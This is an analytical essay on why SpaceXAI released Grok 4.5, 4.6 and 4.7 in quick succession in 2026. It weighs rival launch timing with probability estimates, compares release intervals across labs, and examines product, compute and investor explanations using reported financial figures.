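OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages, starting on September 3 with customers in its Daybreak program, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reported that wider access was due "in the coming days". By September 11, some of the model's capabilities were generally available and others were still restricted or only announced, according to Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). SpaceXAI released Grok 4.7 ten days later.

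The two GPT-6.1 dates are estimates. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) places both models between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 but doesn't give the days. Android Authority, which published the article, numbers its pages serially, and the numbers rose by about 380 a day between July and November. The page about GPT-6.1 Sol has a number that fits September 28. The same method gets the launch dates of Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra right to within about a day, so an error of more than a few days would be surprising.

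The release dates of the Google and Chinese models are less precise. On July 24, Android Authority's *Anthropic's new Claude model comes close to Fable 5* (2026) described Gemini 3.6 as just announced. Gemini 4 must have been on sale by the end of November, when an introductory price for one version expired. The table omits Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, because they are known only to have been on sale by September 21.

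Excluding Chinese models, the closest rival releases to Grok 4.6 were Opus 5, 19 days earlier, and Fable 5.1, 20 days later. SpaceXAI's own products may explain the date better than rival releases do, since the company had released the Grok Bot assistant the day before Grok 4.6, as Hall noted in *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6* (2026).

Grok 4.7 came out 18 days after GPT-6 Astra and about a week before GPT-6.1 Sol. The next release with a firm date was Fable 5.2, 49 days after Grok 4.7.

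### Ahead of some rivals and behind others

SpaceXAI may have hurried to release Grok 4.7 on September 21, before the next models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The dates fit this explanation for OpenAI. GPT-6.1 Sol was also the kind of model most likely to hurt Grok 4.7, which SpaceXAI was selling on price. Keverenge describes GPT-6.1 Sol as part of an effort to offer flagship-level ability at a fraction of the cost. SpaceXAI's launch table compared Grok 4.7 with OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol, and another week or two of delay would have made that comparison look dated.

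It's harder to show that SpaceXAI expected GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 in three versions at once but GPT-6 only as Astra, so an outsider could have guessed that cheaper GPT-6 models were coming. But they couldn't have told when from that alone, and no public forecast of a release date has turned up from before September 21.

The reading fits Anthropic's release dates less well. Anthropic had replaced its top model only three weeks earlier and didn't replace it again until Fable 5.2 on November 9. SpaceXAI could have spent another month on Grok 4.7 and still released it before Fable 5.2.

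The news site Decrypt took the opposite view and called Grok 4.7 late in its headline. That is also right in comparison with GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which already had scores in SpaceXAI's launch post.

In July, Musk estimated that Grok 4.7 would be released in late August or early September, when its main competitors might still have been Fable 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. SpaceXAI's final target was September 12, which it missed by nine days because of repairs. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were already out by the target date, so this last delay did little harm to Grok 4.7's position against them compared with the earlier slippage.

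Expectations for Grok 4.7 had fallen by early September. In August, Musk had said it would surpass every other model. *Grok 4.7 Is Coming Soon* (Maren, 2026), a September 4 post for the API reseller CometAPI, gave a more modest "stretch target" of becoming competitive with Fable 5.1 on coding and long-running work. By then, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6-Astra* had announced the best result yet on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Grok 4.7 later scored 20 points below Fable 5.1 on that test.

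### Evidence of deliberate timing

SpaceXAI did not have enough time to build Grok 4.7 in response to either September launch. Timing was also at issue in a July dispute over Kimi K3. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the White House science adviser accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, which means training a model on Fable 5's outputs. Braden Hancock, a researcher at the Laude Institute, replied that Fable 5 had been public for only a few weeks, too short a time to collect the data, train a model and release it. The gap between GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.7 was even shorter, at 18 days. In that time, a company can change only the release date and some late training.

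xAI may have changed a release date in response to a rival before. It released Grok 4.1 on the evening of November 17, 2025, hours before Google released Gemini 3. VentureBeat described this as an apparent bid to draw some attention away from Google. If so, the benefit was brief, because Grok 4.1 led LMArena's text leaderboard for only a few hours. The leaderboard ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers, and Gemini 3 scored 1501 to Grok 4.1's 1483. A gap of 18 Elo points is small, but the top-ranked model gets most of the attention.

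VentureBeat inferred the motive from the timing alone. xAI also released Grok 4.1 on its website, its apps and X without offering it to developers or saying when it would, then gave developers access two days later. This is some further evidence of haste, but it isn't conclusive either, because companies sometimes release to consumers first for ordinary reasons.

Grok 4.5 may be a better example. On the morning of July 8, 2026, *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* (Moon, 2026) reported that GPT-5.6 would become widely available the next day. Musk had also named July 9 as the date for Grok 4.5, but SpaceXAI released it on July 8, a day before GPT-5.6. Every other release date that Musk forecast for the versions from Grok 4.20 to Grok 4.7 was too early. Grok 4.5 had been in private testing for ten days, which suggests that it was ready and that SpaceXAI was free to choose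 the day. Whether GPT-5.6 influenced that choice is unknown.

Grok 4.7 doesn't fit this pattern. If beating Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had been the priority, SpaceXAI would have needed to release it by the end of August. Musk missed two target dates, the second because the model needed repair. Maren reports that Musk described its initial training as complete on August 12. The remaining supplemental training, reinforcement learning and testing could easily have taken the next 40 days. Nothing suggests that SpaceXAI held back a finished model to time its release.

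A company can release a finished model a day early to get ahead of a rival, but not one that still needs repair. Readiness therefore seems to have decided the week Grok 4.7 came out. But SpaceXAI may have stopped polishing it on September 21 because it expected a cheaper OpenAI model soon.

OpenAI, like SpaceXAI, made late changes to a model. According to Keverenge, early testers of GPT-6.2 complained that the model got stuck in unproductive loops and ended tasks too soon, and OpenAI believed that some of them had missed last-minute improvements.

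SpaceXAI would also have had difficulty timing a launch ahead of a rival's, because rivals don't fully control their release dates. OpenAI needed permission to release GPT-5.6 widely, and it slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra for safety testing, Fried reported. Anthropic took Fable 5 offline three days after its June 9 launch under a US government directive, according to Vonk.

### How often launches coincide by chance

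So many companies release models that launch dates often fall close together, even if no company is timing its launch around another's. Reporters readily see a race when this happens. For example, Android Authority wrote that Anthropic was "not to be outdone" when Opus 5 followed Gemini 3.6 in July.

Suppose that rivals launch three models a month at random times. That is about 0.1 a day, or 0.7 in an average week. The chance that a given week has no launch is e^(−0.7), or about 50%, so the chance of at least one is

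1 − e^(−0.7) ≈ 50%.

A company that picked its release date blindfolded would come out less than a week ahead of some rival half the time.

The calendar above has 12 rival launches in 159 days, or about 2.3 a month, counting models released together as one launch. Six of these launches were of the strongest OpenAI and Anthropic models (GPT-5.6, Opus 5, Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2).

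| Rival launches | Expected in a week | Chance of at least one in the next week | Chance of at least one in the next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three a month | 0.70 | 50% | 10% |
| All 12 in the calendar | 0.53 | 41% | 7% |
| Six leading OpenAI and Anthropic launches | 0.26 | 23% | 4% |

The formula assumes that launches are independent, which isn't quite true, as the pair on September 1 and 3 shows, but this makes little difference here. One of the six leading launches was less than eight days away on 37 of the 152 days from July 1 to November 29, or 24%, compared with 23% from the formula.

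GPT-6.1 Sol came out about a week after Grok 4.7, which is no evidence of planning. Grok 4.5's release one day before GPT-5.6 is more striking, but SpaceXAI had three releases that summer, and there was about a 20% chance that at least one would fall a day before a rival's.

Adding Grok 4.1 somewhat strengthens the case for deliberate timing. Two of the six versions from Grok 4.1 to Grok 4.7 came out a day or less before a major rival. If rivals launched throughout the period at the rate shown in the calendar, that would happen by chance about one time in 15. However, the calculation was made to fit two cases that already looked suspicious, which makes a coincidence seem less likely than it was. It also provides no evidence that Grok 4.6 or Grok 4.7 was deliberately timed.

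### SpaceXAI's pace compared with OpenAI's and Anthropic's

Whether SpaceXAI was unusually fast depends on which rival models are counted. SpaceXAI has one main line of models, and each new version replaces the last. OpenAI and Anthropic each sell several models of different sizes and update them at different times. The table gives the release intervals both ways. Anthropic's count starts with Fable 5 on June 9 because the company released only three main models from July on.

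| Company | Days between all main launches | Average | Days between versions of the top line |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI, July 8 to September 21 | 35, 40 | 38 | 35, 40 |
| OpenAI, July 9 to November 17 | 56, then about 25, 29 and 21 | 33 | 56, 75 |
| Anthropic, June 9 to November 9 | About 21 and 24, then 39 and 69 | 38 | 84, 69 |

If every main launch is counted, SpaceXAI was no faster than the other two companies. Its average time between launches also leaves out the wait for Grok 4.8, which had reached 76 days by December 6. Including that wait raises the average to at least 50 days.

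SpaceXAI updated Grok, its top model line, about twice as often as Anthropic updated Fable. But Fable wasn't clearly Anthropic's best model for the whole summer. The Next Web's *Claude Opus 5 matches Fable on coding at half the price* reports that Opus 5 equaled or beat Fable 5 on most coding and knowledge-work benchmarks. If Opus 5 counts as the top model from July 24, Anthropic's first two intervals between releases become 45 and 39 days, close to SpaceXAI's 35 and 40.

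The Next Web called Opus 5 Anthropic's fourth model in under two months but named only three (Fable 5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5). The fourth is presumably Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with looser safeguards. Even if Fable 5 and Mythos 5 count as one model, Anthropic released a model roughly every four weeks from June 9 to September 1. It came closer than SpaceXAI to the monthly schedule Musk had promised.

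OpenAI was slower in the summer. On September 3 Constellation Research wrote that the company had fallen behind the "breakneck pace" of its rivals, and the 56 days between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra bear this out. Over the previous winter and spring it had been the faster of the two companies. 9to5Mac lists OpenAI's releases from GPT-5.1 in November 2025 to GPT-5.6 in July 2026, five steps in about eight months, or one every 44 to 50 days. Over roughly the same period, Grok went from 4.1 to 4.5 in three steps that averaged 78 days. (OpenAI's version numbers are no steadier than Grok's. GPT-5.4 Thinking came out two days after GPT-5.3 Instant.)

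9to5Mac describes GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, as a "code red" response to Gemini, which suggests that OpenAI, like xAI, was paying attention to Google that winter.

OpenAI sped up again in the autumn, going from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 in 75 days, with two other launches in between. SpaceXAI had also taken 75 days to go from Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.7, with one launch in between. SpaceXAI's summer pace was fast for the company but ordinary for the leading developers, which released models about as quickly at other times of the year.

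During SpaceXAI's pause, its rivals competed on cost. Fable 5.2 produced output up to 30% faster than its predecessor, and Anthropic cut the price from $10 to $8 per million input tokens and from $50 to $40 per million output tokens. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Sol eight days later. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents it as a model for everyday work that does better on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. Rojas reports that Sol costs $2 for input and $10 for output. Grok 4.7 was still cheaper for output, but no longer for input.

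## Business evidence about SpaceXAI's strategy

Grok earned only a small part of SpaceX's AI revenue in the summer of 2026, even though a new version came out every five or six weeks. Most of the revenue came from renting data-center capacity to other AI companies, according to *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*, a Reuters report published by KSL. Because SpaceX went public in June, it now publishes quarterly figures for its AI segment, which covers Grok, X and the data centers.

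| Period | AI revenue | AI operating profit or loss | AI capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | – | −$1.56 billion | – |
| 2025 | – | −$6.36 billion | $12.7 billion |
| January to March 2026 | About $0.82 billion | −$2.5 billion | $7.72 billion |
| April to June 2026 | $2.56 billion | −$1.26 billion | About $15.8 billion |
| July to September 2026 | $7.56 billion | +$0.43 billion | $16.44 billion |

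The figures up to March come from the IPO filing, which The Decoder, Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing* and *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026) summarized. Most second-quarter figures come from SpaceX's (2026) earnings call on August 4. The third-quarter figures come from EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) and 金融界's *SpaceX(SPCX.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese transcript of the October 20 call. First-quarter revenue is calculated from SpaceX's statement that revenue grew 213% in the second quarter.

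SpaceX doesn't report Grok's revenue separately, but the second-quarter figures allow a rough estimate. New cloud contracts brought in $1.6 billion of the segment's $2.56 billion in revenue, leaving about $960 million for everything else. Advertising on X earned about $454 million in the third quarter of 2025 and $538 million a year later, so its second-quarter revenue in 2026 was probably between those amounts. That leaves roughly $400 million to $500 million for Grok and X subscriptions, developers' use of Grok, and data licensing combined. The segment's capital spending that quarter was more than 30 times as much.

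SpaceXAI may have released Grok so often to offer a cheap model for everyday work, to get better models for its own products, to catch up using its computing power and data, or to give investors good news. It may have had more than one of these reasons.

### A cheap model for everyday work

Musk called Grok 4.7 an "everyday workhorse", and SpaceXAI kept token prices low for all three summer versions. Cheap models need frequent updates because rivals can quickly erase a price advantage, as OpenAI's price cuts that summer showed. xAI had taken the same approach before the merger, releasing the much cheaper Grok 4 Fast in September 2025.

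Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, told investors on the August 4 call that token consumption had tripled after Grok 4.5 came out in July and that business customers' feedback had been very positive. These are company claims, and she gave no starting level for token consumption. An agent on a long job can use far more tokens than a chatbot, so consumption could triple without three times as many people using Grok.

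SpaceXAI's development choices count against this explanation. The cost per task rose with each release, and much of the training for Grok 4.7 went into problems that take hours, which are not typical of everyday work. Musk planned Grok 4.8 as an even larger model, with 2.5 trillion parameters.

If SpaceXAI's main aim were cheap everyday work, the next step should have been a smaller model or one that used fewer tokens for the same job. By December 6 the company had released no text model of any size newer than Grok 4.7. "Everyday workhorse" fairly describes how SpaceXAI priced Grok 4.7, but it does little to explain why the model followed Grok 4.6 so quickly.

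### Models for Cursor, Grok Build and Grok Bot

SpaceX's own products, chiefly the coding tools Cursor and Grok Build and the assistant Grok Bot, have a much closer connection to the releases.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Cursor announces a partnership to speed up its model training |
| June 16 | SpaceX signs a binding agreement to buy Cursor's maker, Anysphere, for $60 billion in shares |
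| July 8 | SpaceXAI and Cursor jointly introduce Grok 4.5 |
| August 11 | SpaceXAI releases Grok Bot |
| August 12 | Grok 4.6 comes out, including in Cursor and Grok Build |
| August 14 | Cursor announces that the acquisition is complete |
| September 21 | Grok 4.7 comes out, trained to work in Grok Bot's harness |
| November 30 | Cursor's app becomes Grok Build |

The June date and terms are from Dina (2026), in *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official*. Before then, SpaceX had already agreed that Cursor would receive a $1.5 billion cash breakup fee and another $8.5 billion if the deal fell through, according to The Decoder's report on SpaceX's listing documents.

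SpaceXAI and Cursor worked together on models before the acquisition closed. Peers reported in *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor* that they introduced Grok 4.5 together while Cursor was still a separate company. Cursor (2026) announced the completed acquisition two days after Grok 4.6 came out and called that model "an early look" at what they could build together. The acquisition therefore can't explain the 35-day interval between Grok 4.5 and 4.6, though the partnership may have helped.

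Cursor gave SpaceXAI both training data and customers. The programmers whose work records helped train Grok 4.6 could then use the improved model in the same tool. More frequent releases would let the company learn sooner where a new model fails in real projects. This is a plausible reason to ship often, but SpaceXAI hasn't said that it set its release schedule this way.

Grok Bot seems to have become more important during the autumn. On the October call, Musk said he had never seen a product grow so fast, people were using it more each week, and it might eventually use most of the division's computing power (金融界 has the remarks in Chinese). He gave no user numbers in his opening remarks. Trusted business customers already had early access to Grok Bot, and he expected to offer it to other businesses within weeks. In November he planned to give Grok 4.8 to Grok Bot users before its wider release.

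The November 30 change joined the two coding tools. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the Cursor app kept its agent harness under the new name. *Cursor Is Now Grok Build* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the older Grok Build terminal tool now runs on that harness too. The company told customers that a small team had used Grok Build's agents to rewrite the app in a few weeks, a job it had expected to take several months. Grok Build also runs other companies' models, so this account doesn't show how much of the work Grok did.

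That support for rival models also counts against the explanation, because customers who can choose Claude or GPT inside Grok Build don't need a new Grok every month. SpaceXAI also kept developing its products after September, when the releases had stopped.

Ehsan (2026), in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build*, points out that developers liked Cursor partly for its neutrality and that rivals control access to their own models. If Anthropic or OpenAI withdrew its models from a competitor's tool, SpaceX would need a strong replacement immediately. A good in-house model is therefore useful insurance, even if most customers prefer another model. This gives SpaceXAI a reason to keep Grok close to the best models, but not to update it every month.

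If product needs drive the schedule, SpaceXAI will probably keep training each model for its own harnesses and releasing it there first or at the same time as to outside developers. The plan for Grok 4.8 is consistent with this prediction. If a major model reached outside developers weeks before Grok Bot or Grok Build users, that would be evidence against the idea that product needs drive the schedule.

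### Computing power and SpaceX's engineering data

SpaceX has been quickly adding computing capacity, which companies often measure by the electrical power their data centers can draw. It reported 0.4 gigawatts in mid-2025, 1 gigawatt at the end of March 2026 and 1.4 gigawatts at the end of June. In October Musk expected 2.5 to 3 gigawatts by the end of the year. He also said that SpaceX would install about 200,000 Nvidia GB300 chips in each remaining month, as many chips as the whole cluster that trained Grok 4 had.

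More chips make it easier to train one model while finishing another, which is how Grok 4.7 could follow Grok 4.6 so soon. But SpaceX rents a large share of its capacity to companies it is trying to catch, including Anthropic and Google. It also rents to Reflection AI, a smaller developer. It signed cloud contracts worth $14.1 billion in the second quarter, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). In the first weeks of July it signed another $6.7 billion of business, to run for six months from October. That is about $1.1 billion a month, more than twice what Grok, X subscriptions and data licensing together seem to have earned in the whole second quarter.

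In August, Musk said Grok's share of the company's capacity would fall over time and that he would expect "maybe 10%" to go to Grok training. Ten percent of the 1.4 gigawatts the company had in June is 140 megawatts, about a third of its total capacity a year earlier. At the end of 2026, 10% would be 250 to 300 megawatts. Musk's figure was a loose forecast, and SpaceXAI may have used a much higher share for Grok 4.6 or Grok 4.7.

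Renting out the rest doesn't necessarily mean Grok is a low priority. Bret Johnsen, the chief financial officer, said new computing investments were paying for themselves in less than a year, so the rent could help fund later models. A team also can't always make good use of more chips, because it may lack suitable data or engineers, or be waiting for long reinforcement learning tasks to finish. Still, a company determined above all to catch Anthropic would probably be reluctant to rent it scarce computing power.

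This explanation fits the autumn less well. Grok 4.8 fell behind schedule even though SpaceX was adding capacity faster than ever, and Musk partly blamed the rewrite of the training software. Chips were evidently not limiting the pace at that point.

SpaceX's engineering data can't explain much about the summer's releases either. On August 4, Musk told investors that Grok 5 would incorporate "the entire corpus of SpaceX data", covering about 25 years, and that this would make Grok "by far the best engineer". Grok 5 has not been released, and for Grok 4.7 there is only a reported plan to use some SpaceX data. Such data might have contributed to Grok 4.7's high score for circuit design, but much of the gain on that test came from higher reasoning effort.

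The next good test of whether computing power is the main limit on Grok's progress will come in 2027. SpaceX plans to finish what Musk calls the world's most powerful training cluster by the end of June that year, with 440,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors. If computing power is the main limit, Grok should improve faster after that, through larger models, shorter intervals between releases or both. If the intervals stay long while capacity keeps growing, something else is the main limit.

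### News for investors

SpaceX priced its shares at $135, and they began trading on June 12. They rose 19% on the first day, according to headlines collected by MarketBeat (2026). Sixteen days after the listing, Musk promised a new model every month for the rest of the year.

By early August, SpaceX had reason to want good news about Grok. Fortune (2026) reported that its shares had fallen by about half since their June peak and that investors worried Musk had oversold Grok and space travel. Some insiders would soon be free to sell their shares. SpaceX was also paying for Cursor in shares. If the agreement fixed the price in dollars rather than in number of shares, each fall in the share price would dilute existing shareholders further.

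Musk also told investors in his opening remarks on the August 4 call that Grok 4.6 would "probably" come out the following week and that Grok 4.7 was three or four weeks away. Grok 4.6 came out on time. His estimate put Grok 4.7 between August 25 and September 1, and it came out 20 to 27 days late.

There is little sign that this moved the share price. The shares closed 9.4% higher at $125.33 before the August results, then fell more than 8% in after-hours trading, according to Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026). The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* put the fall at up to 11%. The promise of two Grok releases evidently didn't outweigh the other news investors heard that day. In October, with Grok 4.8 still unreleased, the shares rose more than 8% after the company's results, according to Wheatley's (2026)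 *SpaceX's stock soars as Elon Musk reveals crushing earnings and revenue beat*.

Searches turn up no report of the shares moving because of the Grok releases on July 8, August 12 or September 21. A proper check would compare SpaceX's return on each of those days with what the wider market would predict:

abnormal return = SpaceX's return − *β* × market return

Here *β* measures how strongly the shares usually move with the market. Adjusting for the market might still not show whether the releases moved the shares. If, for illustration, SpaceX's abnormal returns typically vary by 4 percentage points a day, the average over three release days would vary by about 4/√3 ≈ 2.3 points by chance, so an average gain of 3% would be unremarkable. Musk had also announced rough dates for all three models, so investors may have reacted to his posts before the releases.

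The release dates are a better argument against the investor explanation. To impress investors, SpaceXAI would ideally have released Grok 4.6 before the August 4 results, but it came out eight days after them. SpaceXAI also released no new model shortly before the October 20 results, when one would have helped. Musk could not have sold his own shares after a favorable Grok launch either, because a lockup agreement prevents him from selling until 2027, according to *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026).

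Investor demand is a good explanation for why Musk kept announcing release dates and model sizes in advance, though he made similar promises about Grok before the listing. It does not explain the dates themselves well. If investor demand does drive the releases, future ones should tend to fall shortly before earnings reports or share sales, and SpaceXAI should be reluctant to postpone them, though it delayed Grok 4.7 in September for repairs.

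### Signs that the plan kept changing

All four explanations assume that SpaceXAI was following a plan, but its people, names and targets changed a great deal in 2026. About a week after SpaceX bought the company, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, two of xAI's 12 founders, announced they were leaving. Four others had already left or stepped back, so half the founding team was gone. The fastest releases came several months later. By then, either the company had replaced the founders' expertise, perhaps partly through Cursor, or the work no longer depended on them.

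The name changes are weaker evidence. A company can rename a division without changing what its engineers do, and Musk seems not to care much which name is used. On the October call he told investors they could call it SpaceX Super Intelligence, SpaceX SI or something else. Retiring the Cursor name is more significant, because SpaceX had paid $60 billion for the business less than four months earlier and its customers knew the name.

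SpaceX's spending forecasts show a change of plan. In August, Johnsen told investors to expect capital spending in each of the next two quarters to be similar to the second quarter's $18.4 billion. Third-quarter spending was close to that, at $19.6 billion, but in October the company raised its fourth-quarter plan to between $35 billion and $40 billion, about twice what it had suggested 11 weeks earlier. Over the same period, Musk's expectation for the end of 2027 rose from closer to 10 gigawatts than 5 to about 13.

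In August Musk said Grok 5 should be out before the end of the year, but by November he thought it might slip into 2027. So SpaceX was expanding its data centers faster than planned while its largest model fell further behind schedule. That suggests the company responds quickly to demand for computing power but has less control over its research schedule. A carefully planned sequence of monthly releases, each with its own strategic purpose, therefore seems unlikely.

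### What changed after the merger

xAI had been building Grok for nearly three years by the time of the merger. The table separates what existed before the merger from what came later, and shows how strong the evidence is for each later change.

| | Before the merger | After the merger | Support for the later change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | xAI was making large losses | $85.7 billion from the share sale, $25 billion from bonds | Stated by SpaceX |
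| Computing power | 0.4 gigawatts in mid-2025 | 1 gigawatt in March, 1.4 in June | Stated by SpaceX |
| Coding data | Posts from X, other training text | Records of programmers using Cursor | Stated by SpaceXAI for Grok 4.6 |
| SpaceX engineering data | No known use | Promised for Grok 5, possibly some in Grok 4.7 | Promise stated by Musk, use in Grok 4.7 reported only as a plan |
| Customers | Users of X and Grok | Cursor's users and a combined sales force | Acquisition stated by both companies, effect on Grok's pace inferred |

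The table probably overstates how much the merger contributed to computing power. Large data centers take months to build, so xAI must have started much of the capacity that SpaceX reported in March before the merger. xAI also already had a big audience. Grok's AI features had 117 million monthly users in March, according to the filing figures in *xAI burned $6.4B last year*. That was largely because xAI had bought X a year earlier.

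The share sale also came too late to pay for pretraining the base model for Grok 4.5 and 4.6, which reportedly finished in May, since SpaceX listed in June. The new funds could have helped with Grok 4.7, whose base was still in training that summer, and with later work. Before the listing, SpaceX had other resources, including a $20 billion bridge loan, but its cash balance fell from $24.75 billion at the end of 2025 to $15.85 billion at the end of March, as Morningstar reported. The balance then rose to $100 billion, including marketable securities, by the end of June.

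Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, couldn't have paid for the company's AI infrastructure by itself. The segment that includes Starlink made an operating profit of $1.7 billion in the second quarter, about a ninth of what SpaceX spent on AI infrastructure. The merger's main financial benefit was therefore access to investment and loans on a scale that xAI might have struggled to raise alone.

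Cursor is the clearest case. Its $60 billion price was nearly a quarter of the $250 billion at which the merger had valued xAI, a lot for a loss-making company to pay on its own. SpaceX could pay in publicly traded shares. xAI could still have formed a training partnership with Cursor, like the one that produced Grok 4.5 and 4.6, but without buying the company it would have had no guarantee of keeping Cursor's tool, data or customers.
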